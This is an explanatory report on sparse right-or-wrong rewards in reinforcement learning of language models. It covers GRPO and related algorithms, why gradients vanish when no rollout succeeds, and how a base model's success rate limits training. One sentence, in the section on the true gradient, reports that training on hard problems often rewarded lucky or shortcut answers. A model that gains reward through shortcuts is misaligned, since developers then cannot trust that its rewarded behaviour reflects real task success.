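# Sparse rewards in reinforcement learning of language models: what happens when no attempt succeeds, and what can be done

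## How language models are trained on a right-or-wrong reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned a reward. AI developers use it to make language models better at mathematics, programming and other work where a computer can check the result. The reward is usually 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, and this simple scheme works surprisingly well. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a model called R1-Zero this way. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It had no worked solutions to copy, and its only other reward was for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

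However, trial and error works only if some trials succeed. When a model never solves a problem, every attempt earns the same reward of 0, and the model may have nothing to learn from. Researchers call a reward *sparse* when it is zero for nearly all attempts and gives no information about the steps within them. Most of the concepts needed to explain what goes wrong under a sparse reward appear in a single ordinary training step.

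### One prompt, eight attempts

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it draws one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities along a whole response y to a prompt x gives the probability of that response:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

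The *policy* is the model viewed as this distribution over responses. Its parameters θ are the weights that training adjusts. The *base model* is the policy at the start of a reinforcement learning run, whatever training it had before. The variety of a policy's responses depends on the *entropy* of its next-token choices, −Σ π log π over the vocabulary. Entropy is close to zero when one token has nearly all the probability and large when the probability is spread over many tokens.

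Suppose the prompt asks for the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 13, which is 9. The training software samples a group of G complete responses, called *rollouts*, from the policy; here G is eight. A rollout may try several approaches and backtrack before giving its final answer in a box. A small program then compares the boxed answer with 9. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar rule on competition problems, giving 1 if the response contained the correct final answer and 0 if it did not. For programming tasks, DeepSeek ran the model's code against test cases. A single score for the finished response y to a prompt x is an *outcome reward*, r(x, y). It does not depend on how the model reached the answer, so a rollout with sound reasoning and one slip at the end gets 0, while a lucky guess gets 1.

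The policy's *success rate* p on a prompt is the probability that one rollout earns the reward. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k independent rollouts does, so that

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.25, a group of eight contains at least one success about 90% of the time. With p = 0.01, this drops to about 8%. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@k to gauge whether a problem is solvable during training, because it measures whether a batch of rollouts can yield any positive signal.

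A real run does this for many prompts at once. Each training step for R1-Zero used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Each rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long (later 65,536), and the run lasted 10,400 steps.

### From rewards to a gradient

Training aims to maximise the expected reward,

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)],

where x comes from the set of training prompts and y from the policy. For a single prompt and a 0-or-1 reward, J is simply the success rate p. The awkward part is that nobody can differentiate a checker. It returns 0 or 1 for a finished text, with no indication of how a slightly different text would have scored.

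REINFORCE, a method that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round this by differentiating the probabilities instead. For one prompt, J is the sum over all possible responses of π(y | x) · r(x, y). The reward of a given response does not depend on the weights, so only π changes when the weights do, and because ∇π = π ∇log π, the gradient comes out as

∇J = Σ r(x, y) ∇π(y | x) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x)].

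This is an average over the policy's own responses, so a sample of rollouts can estimate it. The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction in weight space that makes response y more probable, and the reward sets how far to go in that direction. This term is a sum over tokens, and the reward multiplies every token's contribution by the same amount, including the tokens of a mistake corrected later in the rollout.

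In this raw form, only successes change the weights, and the gradient estimate is very noisy. Practitioners therefore subtract a *baseline* b from the reward. This leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as b does not depend on the response, because the probabilities sum to one: E[b ∇log π] = b Σ ∇π = b ∇(Σ π) = b ∇1 = 0. The difference r − b is the *advantage*. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, so failures now contribute as well.

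A good baseline is a guess at the reward the policy would earn on average. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to make that guess. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the second network, which is typically about as large as the policy itself and hard to train when only the last token receives a score. In its place DeepSeek's researchers used the average reward of the rollouts in the group, and named the method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its advantage for rollout i is

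Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

with the mean and the standard deviation taken over the group. Liu and colleagues argued for leaving out the division, and called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"):

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r).

(Strictly, a rollout's own reward enters the mean, so the baseline is not quite independent of the response. The effect is only to shrink every advantage by the constant factor (G − 1)/G, which the size of the update step can absorb.)

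When two of the eight rollouts on the remainder problem reach 9, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.

| Rollout | Final answer | Reward | Advantage, Dr. GRPO | Advantage, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | none before the length limit | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
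| 6 | 9 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | 12 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The advantages in each column sum to zero, up to rounding, because the positive advantages of the two successes cancel the negative advantages of the six failures. The update averages Aᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x) over the group, does the same for the other prompts in the batch, and moves the weights a small step in the resulting direction.

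Dividing by the standard deviation rescales all the advantages within a group equally, but it changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others. If only one of the eight rollouts had succeeded, its advantage would have been 0.875 under Dr. GRPO but 2.65 under GRPO, because rewards that are nearly all alike have a small standard deviation. GRPO thus gives extra weight to prompts that the policy gets almost always wrong or almost always right. Liu and colleagues regard this as a bias. They also object to GRPO's division of each rollout's contribution by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. When they removed both divisions in training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its incorrect responses became substantially shorter. The original formula is still in use. It appears in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), and *AgentMath*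 (2025) uses it with a small constant added to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

### Fresh and stale data

Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so developers like to make several updates from each batch. DeepSeek's software generated 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 portions, and made one update with each. From the second update on, the policy differed slightly from the one that had generated the rollouts. Responses sampled from the model being trained are *on-policy* data. Responses from any other source, such as a different model or a person, are *off-policy*, and rollouts from a slightly older version of the model are slightly off-policy. To correct for the mismatch, the update multiplies each token's contribution by an *importance weight*, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated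 it.

Two further methods keep the policy from moving too far. The first is *clipping*, which GRPO takes from PPO. It sets a range around 1 for each token's importance weight, such as 0.8 to 1.2. A token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its weight rises above this range, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its weight falls below it.

The *KL penalty* lowers the objective by a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from those of a reference model. Many recent runs omit it because, as Liu and colleagues argue, it mainly keeps the policy from producing text unlike what a learned reward model was trained on, and a rule that compares answers doesn't need this safeguard.

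Neither the importance weight nor clipping is essential to the argument about sparse rewards. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, point out that when every update uses fresh rollouts, the importance weight is exactly 1 and clipping drops out of the formula. Using fresh rollouts does seem to matter a good deal. A commentary, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), describes training runs that collapse because of numerical differences between the sampling software and the training software, differences too small to affect the quality of the text.

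### Copying an answer and checking one

The main alternative is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which trains the model on *demonstrations*: correct solutions written by a person, by another model or by an earlier run. Its loss is

L = −E[Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)],

where x and y now both come from the collection of demonstrations. Lowering the loss makes each token of the given solution more probable. *DeepSeekMath* sets the two methods side by side in a way that makes the relation plain. Both follow ∇log π(y | x) times a coefficient. In SFT the coefficient is always 1 and the text comes from outside, whereas in reinforcement learning the coefficient depends on the reward and the text comes from the policy.

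So SFT needs a full solution to the remainder problem, while reinforcement learning needs only the number 9 and a program to check answers against it. This is a large practical advantage because final answers and test cases are plentiful, while long worked solutions of the kind that reasoning models produce are, according to Qu and colleagues, prohibitively expensive to collect. However, reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy already produces occasionally, whereas a demonstration can teach the model to solve a problem it has never solved. This is one reason developers often run SFT first.

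Some methods in between sample from the model, keep the rollouts with correct answers, and run SFT on those. *DeepSeekMath* compares two versions of this on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, one sampling from the initial model and the other from the current model. They did about equally well early on, but the version with fresh samples did clearly better later. GRPO did better than either, but its run differed from the other two in two ways. It penalised wrong answers through negative advantages, and it took its scores from a learned reward model instead of a simple check. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the negative advantages caused the improvement.

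### One bit for thousands of tokens

A rollout can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and at the end of it the training software receives a 0 or a 1, which is at most one bit of information. *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy gradient provides a fixed amount per rollout, so with rollouts of a few thousand tokens the policy gradient provides about a thousand times less information per token. At one bit per rollout, the whole R1-Zero run of 5.3 million rollouts provided at most 5.3 million bits, well under a megabyte. The company's researchers also found that they could train an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems just as well by adjusting an add-on of only 3 million weights as by adjusting all of the model's weights.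 This fits the estimate, but it is indirect evidence, because the size of a sufficient add-on does not show how many bits the training absorbed.

The 2026 commentary suggests, speculatively by its own description, that so little information can have a large effect because all of it concerns what the developer wants, whereas most of what a model learns from predicting text has no bearing on whether it solves the task. On this view, reinforcement learning can precisely adjust a model that is already close, but it cannot supply abilities that take many bits to specify. A rollout yields at most one bit on average, and only when half of the rollouts succeed. At a success rate of one in a thousand, the average is about a hundredth of a bit.

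This problem arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb, jump and dodge through a long sequence before scoring any points. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, estimated that random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2020), in *First return, then explore*, trained a simulated robot arm to place an object on a particular shelf, and PPO never encountered a reward in a billion frames.

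Language models start out far more likely to succeed than a random policy, but on hard problems they too can fail every attempt. When Qu and colleagues gave a 4-billion-parameter model 32 attempts at each problem in a standard set of maths questions, it solved fewer than half of the problems. In the table above, the policy could learn only from the contrast between rollouts 2 and 6 and the other six. This report covers what happens to training when no attempt succeeds, and what could take the place of the missing successes.

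## Why the gradient vanishes when every attempt fails

Suppose all eight rollouts on the remainder problem end in a wrong answer. Every reward is 0, so the group's average reward is 0, and so is every advantage. The update multiplies each ∇log π(yᵢ | x) by its advantage, which is 0, and adds up the results. This prompt therefore contributes nothing to the change in the model's weights, even if the model wrote a hundred thousand tokens.

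A sample of more than eight rollouts might have contained a success. How much that would help depends on the true policy gradient, which is the average update over infinitely many rollouts. When p is tiny, the true gradient is tiny too. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* that an estimate of the gradient can be correct on average and still be exactly zero for many groups. More rollouts make these zeros rarer but don't make the true gradient any larger.

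### How often a group gives no signal

All G rollouts fail with probability 1 − pass@G, or (1 − p)^G, and all of them succeed with probability p^G. GRPO's advantages are zero in both cases. The chance that a group contains at least one success and at least one failure is therefore

P(mixed group) = 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G.

For groups of eight this gives:

| Success rate p | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Mixed group |
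|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 66% | almost never | 34% |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | almost never | 0.8% |

When the success rate p is far below 1/G, where G is the group size, the chance that a group contains both successes and failures is roughly Gp, so halving the success rate halves the number of useful groups. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives the success rate below which most groups give no signal, which is about 8.3% for groups of eight.

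The formula describes a single prompt, and putting a model's average success rate into it gives too rosy a picture. Imagine a training set in which half of the problems have p = 0.5 and the other half have p = 0. The average is 0.25, for which the formula predicts that 32% of groups of four give no signal. The real share is 56%, because groups on the impossible half never give any. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that differences between prompts can never lower the share below the prediction from the average. (The function p^G + (1 − p)^G curves upwards, so this is a case of Jensen's inequality.)

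They also counted such groups while training a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, with groups of four. Of the 800 groups in the training log, 69.25% gave no signal: all four rollouts were wrong in 54.75% of groups and right in 14.5%. If the model's initial accuracy of about 25% had applied equally to every problem, the expected share would have been 32%. This was only one training run, so the exact figure matters less than the gap. They estimated the share at 90% for groups of two, but that estimate treats success rates measured on training rollouts as the true rates, and a problem the model fails a handful of times may still have a p well above zero.

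*SFT Overtraining* reports that 85% of groups provided no gradient at the worst point of training. In *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (2026), 83% of individual rollouts on a set of short programming tasks earned no reward. The problem has several names, including zero-variance groups, gradient starvation and, in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), advantage collapse. That paper proposes tracking the rate of such groups during training because it predicts final performance. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-fail problems and a model's relative performance across checkpoints. This correlation does not show that the missing signal held the model back, because a weaker model fails more problems whatever the reason for its weakness.

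### The true gradient at a small success rate

Write s for ∇log π(y | x). Its average over the policy's own responses is zero, which is the fact that makes a baseline harmless. Splitting that average into correct and wrong responses gives

p · E[s | correct] + (1 − p) · E[s | wrong] = 0.

With a 0-or-1 reward, the policy gradient is ∇J = E[r s] = p · E[s | correct]. This can be split into p(1 − p) · E[s | correct] and p² · E[s | correct]. By the equation above, the p² part equals −p(1 − p) · E[s | wrong], and so

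∇J = p(1 − p) · (E[s | correct] − E[s | wrong]).

The term in brackets is the difference between the average correct response and the average wrong one. The factor in front is the variance of the reward, and it scales the effect of this difference on the weights. It is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. The difference may grow as p falls, but it cannot be longer than 2BT if no token's gradient is longer than B and no response has more than T tokens.

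When the probability of success p is 0, there is no gradient, and *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no rule for choosing prompts can create one. A language model gives almost every text some probability, so p is seldom exactly zero, but a p of 10⁻¹² is no better in practice.

The same identity holds for a single group. If a fraction p̂ of its rollouts succeed, Dr. GRPO's update equals p̂(1 − p̂) times the difference between the average s of the successes and the average s of the failures. When every rollout fails, p̂ = 0 and the update is zero. With one success in eight, p̂(1 − p̂) is 0.11, nearly half of the 0.25 for an evenly split group. So at p = 0.001, the nonzero updates are not especially small, but they are rare, and each depends on a single successful rollout.

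*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports ten runs that each trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on a single hard problem. In three of them the reward stayed at 0 throughout, and the model's accuracy on a separate set of 500 maths problems hardly changed, ending between 62.8% and 64.0% compared with 64.0% before training. Four other runs also started with an average reward of 0.00, but the model must have eventually solved the problem, because the reward climbed to 0.98 or higher. In those four runs, accuracy on the separate problems ended between 59.2% and 70.2%, so evidently only some of the rare successes were worth reinforcing. The researchers found that training on harmful hard problems often rewarded lucky or shortcut answers.

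GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the factor in front of the contrast. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that it becomes √(p(1 − p)), so that

‖∇L‖ ≤ 2BT √(p(1 − p)),

where L is the GRPO loss for one prompt and ‖·‖ denotes length. They use this to argue for training on problems of middling difficulty. On this formula, the factor shrinks only 16-fold between p = 0.5 and p = 0.001, compared with 250-fold without the division. That makes GRPO look much better at low success rates than it is. The derivation replaces each group's mean and standard deviation by their long-run values, which is a poor approximation when nearly every group is all-fail. With groups of eight at p = 0.001, GRPO's average update is only about a twelfth of what the formula gives.

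Rescaling the update would not make it more reliable in any case. Song and colleagues make this precise with a signal-to-noise ratio. Pick any one direction in weight space and let z be the component along it of one rollout's contribution r · s. Since z is zero unless the rollout succeeds, its average is p · m₁ and its mean square is p · m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the average and the mean square among successes only. The ratio of signal to noise is then

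|p · m₁| / √(p · m₂) = √p · |m₁| / √m₂ ≤ √p,

because m₁² can never exceed m₂. The number of rollouts needed to estimate an average reliably grows with the inverse square of this ratio, which is at least 1/p. At a success rate of one in a thousand, then, it takes on the order of a thousand rollouts just to learn whether a given component of the gradient is positive or negative. Multiplying the reward by ten multiplies signal and noise alike.

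### Eight failures under different algorithms

Not every algorithm goes quiet after eight failures:

| Algorithm | Advantage of each failed rollout | Effect of the all-fail group |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, rewards 0 and 1, no baseline | 0 | None |
| GRPO and Dr. GRPO | 0 | None |
| REINFORCE, rewards −1 and +1, no baseline | −1 | Pushes down all eight responses |
| PPO with a learned critic | 0 minus the predicted reward | Pushes responses down until the critic predicts 0 |

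Training on raw 0-or-1 rewards differs from GRPO only when at least one rollout succeeds. If all eight rollouts are correct, for example, the raw rewards still reinforce them, whereas GRPO gives each one an advantage of zero.

Scoring failures as −1 and successes as +1 makes the expected reward 2p − 1, which has its maximum in the same place as p. Each failure now lowers the probability of the text that the model has just written. If p = 0, every response is wrong, so the average of −s over wrong responses is the average over all responses, which is zero. The weights still move at every step, but the movement is random noise with no useful direction.

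When p is above zero, the update from all-fail groups has a small useful component. Nie and colleagues prove that these groups push the policy, on average, along (1 − p)^(G−1) · ∇p, a direction that raises the success rate. Wrong responses lose probability and everything else gains it, including correct responses. They describe this signal as full strength, but that is true only relative to ∇p, which is itself proportional to p(1 − p). Each failure also adds noise of ordinary size, so the signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p, whereas with 0/1 rewards it shrinks in proportion to √p. If correct and wrong responses have gradients of similar size, a run at p = 0.001 needs about 250 times as many rollouts with −1/+1 rewards as with 0/1 rewards to estimate the direction equally well.

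The optimizer can also prevent the cancellation. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) analyses training in which a group's advantages do not sum to zero, as happens here. Under Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, the net update moves all rarely sampled tokens by the same amount. When the update makes the sampled tokens less likely, it raises the probability of the many unlikely tokens, most of which are useless.

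Experiments on −1/+1 rewards have given mixed results. In Nie and colleagues' runs with groups of four, these rewards raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 25.5% to 73.8% in 200 steps, averaged over seven runs, while GRPO-style advantages reached 28.4%. In the run that they examined most closely, the share of all-fail groups fell from 70% to 10%. With groups of eight, the gap was smaller, with 85.8% for −1/+1 rewards and 81.7% for GRPO, and on a harder test GRPO did better, with 32.3% against 29.3%. A 2-billion-parameter model did not improve with −1/+1 rewards.

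The large gain may also be weak evidence about problems that a model truly cannot solve. In a separate test that allowed responses of up to 512 tokens, the untrained 9-billion-parameter model answered 81.4% of a sample of GSM8K questions correctly, whereas the training runs with groups of four cut responses off at 256 tokens. Many of the failures were therefore probably due to length or answer format, and making a common bad response less likely is effective when the model can already produce a good alternative.

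Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, took the opposite view. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with −1/+1 rewards and four rollouts per prompt, then tried removing different kinds of groups. Dropping the all-fail groups raised the training reward considerably, while dropping the all-correct ones did little. They concluded that GRPO's main advantage over plain REINFORCE is that it discards all-fail groups, which otherwise contribute noisy and misleading gradients. But subtracting the group's average reward also gives all-fail groups a zero gradient, and that variant brought no improvement. The noise argument is sound for very small p, but it does not seem to fully explain their results.

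PPO's second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from the response so far. With a 0-or-1 reward, as *TPPO* (2026) notes, the correct prediction is the probability that the continuation succeeds. In the simplest version of PPO, a token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's prediction just before that token. While the critic still predicts a reward above 0, every token in a failed response gets a negative advantage. Since the prediction does not depend on which token comes next, the resulting gradients also average to zero when p = 0. After enough failures, the critic learns to predict 0, and the advantages and gradient vanish as they do in GRPO.

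A critic could in principle do better, because it trains on all the prompts in the data. It might learn from solved problems what a promising partial solution looks like and recognise one in a failed attempt at an unsolved problem. Current critics do not seem able to do this. In experiments with models of 4 and 8 billion parameters, *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that critics' predictions systematically fail to follow changes in the chance of success within a response. *TPPO* gives an example in which that chance fell but the critic predicted a slight rise.

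### What still moves the weights

The model's weights can still change when every attempt at a problem fails. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) note in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* that an all-fail group loses only its reward-driven contribution. Other prompts in the batch still change the shared weights, which can raise or lower p on the unsolved problem. The loss may also contain terms that do not depend on the reward.

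A KL penalty is one of these. At the start, the policy and the reference model are usually identical, so the penalty has no effect. Later, it draws the model back towards the original behaviour that failed on the prompt. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty* tested this on 190 problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. During GRPO training on these problems alone, the advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the update.

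Some developers add an entropy bonus, which favours more evenly spread next-token probabilities. The bonus still produces a gradient when all eight attempts fail, but that gradient does not depend on which alternatives are correct. It can make a correct response more likely if the model was stuck on one wrong approach, but less likely if the correct response depends on a long series of confident choices.

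Momentum in the optimizer also keeps the weights moving for a while after the gradient reaches zero, because Adam updates them along a running average of past gradients. They continue in the direction set by earlier batches. At the usual setting, the average shrinks by 10% per step and takes about 22 steps to fall to a tenth of its size.

Training at a near-zero success rate can therefore collapse as well as stall. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account, describes both outcomes on a code-editing task with almost no successes. One phase of training stayed at zero. In another, entropy dropped from 0.42 to 0.03 within 30 steps and outputs shrank to about four tokens. The account attributes this to the combination of a binary reward, a low solve rate and symmetric clipping. But zero advantages cannot lower entropy by themselves, so the collapse more likely came from the few groups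 that did contain a success, or from some other part of the update.

### An earlier theorem for any bounded reward

The identity above assumes a 0-or-1 reward. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, had already proved a more general result, before the current wave of reasoning models. For a prompt x and any reward between −1 and 1,

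‖∇J(x)‖ ≤ 6 · L · γ · STD^(2/3).

Here ∇J(x) is the gradient of the expected reward on prompt x, L is the length of the output in tokens, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses to x. Finally, γ measures how much the network's raw next-token scores can change when the weights change slightly. It is the largest operator norm of the Jacobian of those scores with respect to the weights, over all positions and all possible partial outputs.

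For a 0-or-1 reward, STD is √(p(1 − p)), so at p = 0.001 the last factor is about 0.1. The corresponding factor in the exact identity is 0.001, so the theorem's bound is loose here. The theorem is useful because it covers graded rewards and does not involve the average reward. A model whose responses all score 0.6 is stuck in the same way as one whose responses all score 0. Razin and colleagues also show that PPO's expected gradient obeys the same bound at the start of each round of updates, and approximately obeys it while the policy remains close to the one that generated the data.

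They looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using GPT-2 and T5-base, both tiny by current standards. Three of the datasets contained many prompts where the reward was low on average and barely varied: NarrativeQA (answering questions about a passage), ToTTo (describing a table in a sentence) and CommonGen (writing a sentence from given concepts). Often this was because the models had only learned to continue text, so they carried on with the passage and ignored the question.

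PPO changed the rewards on such prompts less than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between the initial standard deviation of a prompt's reward and the size of the later change in that reward was 0.48 under PPO and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. PPO also did worse relative to supervised fine-tuning on datasets where prompts with little reward variation were more common. These results alone don't show whether the cause is a tiny true gradient or a poor estimate of it, since both problems occur when a model never samples a good answer.

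To separate them, Razin and colleagues used classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the true gradient exactly. They first trained small networks to spread their probability over several random labels for each example. They then rewarded one label per example, and for some examples they chose a label to which the network had learned to give a very low probability. Even with exact gradients, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, but supervised fine-tuning quickly succeeded. This is the clearest evidence that the tiny gradient is an obstacle by itself, although the tasks are very different from language generation. For a simplified linear model, they also proved that the time needed grows at least as 1/STD² for reinforcement learning, but only as ln(1/STD) for supervised fine-tuning.

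### Why larger steps do not help

Raising the learning rate does not make up for a prompt's small gradient, because it multiplies the update of the whole batch. A prompt whose attempts all fail still contributes zero, and a prompt with a tiny gradient keeps its tiny share, while all the other prompts move the weights further than the developer intended.

Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients. As Razin and colleagues explain, it does this only after adding up the gradients of the batch, so prompts with small gradients still contribute little compared with the others. If the gradient of the whole batch is near zero, Adam enlarges the step, but it enlarges the noise along with the signal. With common settings, the first nonzero gradient after a long run of zeros produces a step of about three times the nominal learning rate, however small that gradient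 is: (1 − 0.9)/√(1 − 0.999) ≈ 3.2. If the gradient comes from one lucky rollout, that rollout alone determines the step's direction.

Razin and colleagues tried the usual adjustments on NarrativeQA, where PPO with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.101. Learning rates 10, 100 and 1,000 times higher gave 0.012, 0.053 and 0.039. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, gave between 0.044 and 0.077. An entropy bonus gave 0.080 at its weakest setting and less at stronger ones. More randomness makes the responses more varied, but there are so many possible texts that hardly any of the added variety is correct. Supervised training beforehand was the only thing they tried that made a large difference.

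## How the base model's success rate limits training

Researchers estimate a model's success rate p on a problem by sampling responses and counting the correct ones. When they report that a model never solves a problem, they mean that it gave no correct answer in n attempts of at most L tokens each. The true success rate may still be well above zero, and its size determines whether training on the problem will fail or just take a long time.

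### What "never succeeds" means

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so n failures in a row are strong evidence only against success rates higher than about 3/n.

| Attempts, all failed | Highest p that would give this result 5% of the time | Chance of a success in a group of eight at that p |
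|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 95% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 53% |
| 128 | 2.3% | 17% |
| 512 | 0.58% | 4.6% |

This caution applies to the result from Qu and colleagues, in which Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved fewer than half of the problems from the DAPO-Math-17K training set. The model had 32 attempts per problem, each up to 16,000 tokens long. The unsolved problems are a lot of unused training data, but 32 failures prove little, as the second row of the table shows. Some of these problems could have success rates of several per cent, and ordinary GRPO would soon find correct answers to those.

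The main experiments used harder problems, keeping only those that the same model failed 128 times in a row with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. On a second evaluation of this set, the untrained model scored 0.57% at pass@1 and 7.42% at pass@16. These scores are consistent with the earlier failures because a problem with a success rate of 0.57% has a 48% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts. Filtering a large pool this way therefore keeps many problems that the model can sometimes solve but happened to fail every time. Ordinary reinforcement learning on this set alone then raised pass@1 to 13.55%. In a smaller experiment with a single hard problem, the reward often stayed at zero until one chance success, after which the model learned quickly.

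Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, used a stricter filter. They chose 1,000 maths problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, already trained on worked reasoning, failed to solve in 512 attempts each. They then kept sampling from the same model until they had one correct solution to every problem, which they needed for PrefixRL, a method that starts rollouts from partial solutions. The model's success rate was therefore above zero on all 1,000 problems.

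A training run may still never sample those successes. Runs in this study processed 128 problems per step for 400 steps. With 1,000 problems and eight rollouts per visit, each problem gets about 51 visits and 410 rollouts, fewer than the 512 attempts that had already failed. A problem is therefore out of reach for a particular run when p is well below one divided by the total number of rollouts the problem gets in that run, unless training on other problems raises p in the meantime.

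The length limit matters as well. A response that the software cuts off before the final answer gets a reward of 0 however good it was, so the success rate that training sees is

p(L) = p · P(length ≤ L | correct),

where p is the success rate without a limit. Suppose a model solves a problem 30% of the time, but only one correct solution in fifty fits within the limit. The measured success rate is 0.6%, and 95% of groups of eight contain no success. On paper this looks like one of the hard problems above. Qu and colleagues found that such problems often pose little difficulty in training, because the model learns to shorten its reasoning and does not have to discover a new approach. They therefore let responses run to as many as 32,000 tokens when deciding which problems were hard. Training itself used a limit of about 16,000, so the success rate during training was if anything lower than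 the measured one.

Sampling settings can also hide successes. Many evaluations sample each token from only the most likely candidates, such as the top 50. A solution that needs the 51st candidate at some position then has zero probability of being sampled, even though the model assigns it a positive probability.

### Response coverage

Theorists need one number for how well a base model handles a whole set of prompts. The average success rate is a poor choice because it barely registers the hardest problems. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, use *response coverage*, which for a 0-or-1 reward is

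C = E[1/p(x)],

where p(x) is the success rate on prompt x and the average runs over the prompts. A model with success rate p needs 1/p attempts on average to produce its first correct answer, so C is the average number of attempts per prompt. Confusingly, a lower number means better coverage.

Take ten problems. The model solves nine of them half the time and the tenth once in 10,000 attempts. Then

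C = (9 × 2 + 10,000) / 10 ≈ 1,002.

Without the tenth problem, C would be 2. If the success rate on that problem fell to one in a million, C would rise to roughly 100,000, while the average success rate would stay at about 45%.

This sensitivity makes C the right measure when the goal is to solve every problem, but not when solving most of them is enough. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, fails on a prompt with probability (1 − p)^N. This is at most 1/(Np), so the average failure rate is at most C/N. In the example, reducing the average failure rate to 1% takes about 23,000 responses per prompt, nearly all of them needed because of one problem. Solving the other nine takes only a handful of responses per prompt.

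*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) includes this choice in a measure called the *likelihood quantile*. A developer chooses a share ε of prompts that may be given up, and the quantile is the lowest success rate among the prompts that remain after the hardest are dropped. For the ten problems, it is 0.5 if ε is 20% and 0.0001 if ε is 5%. Giving up 5% of prompts instead of 20% can therefore multiply the number of attempts needed by thousands.

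### How many attempts learning takes

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu work out how much training is needed for a simplified language model. Training adjusts only the final linear layer, which turns fixed internal features into next-token probabilities. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, N tokens long, from a vocabulary of k tokens. They also assume that some setting of the weights always scores the correct next token above every other token by a margin γ, as long as the preceding tokens are correct. The reward is 1 for the correct response and 0 for anything else. The update is plain REINFORCE without a baseline, so failed attempts don't change the weights.

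In this setting each success works like a demonstration, since the model raises the probability of a response known to be correct. About 1/γ² such corrections are enough to learn the task. If the base model produces the correct response with probability α, each correction costs about 1/α attempts. Reaching an error rate of ε also takes about 1/ε prompts for every 1/γ², with one reward check on each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the total number of reward checks is

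(1/α + 1/ε) / γ².

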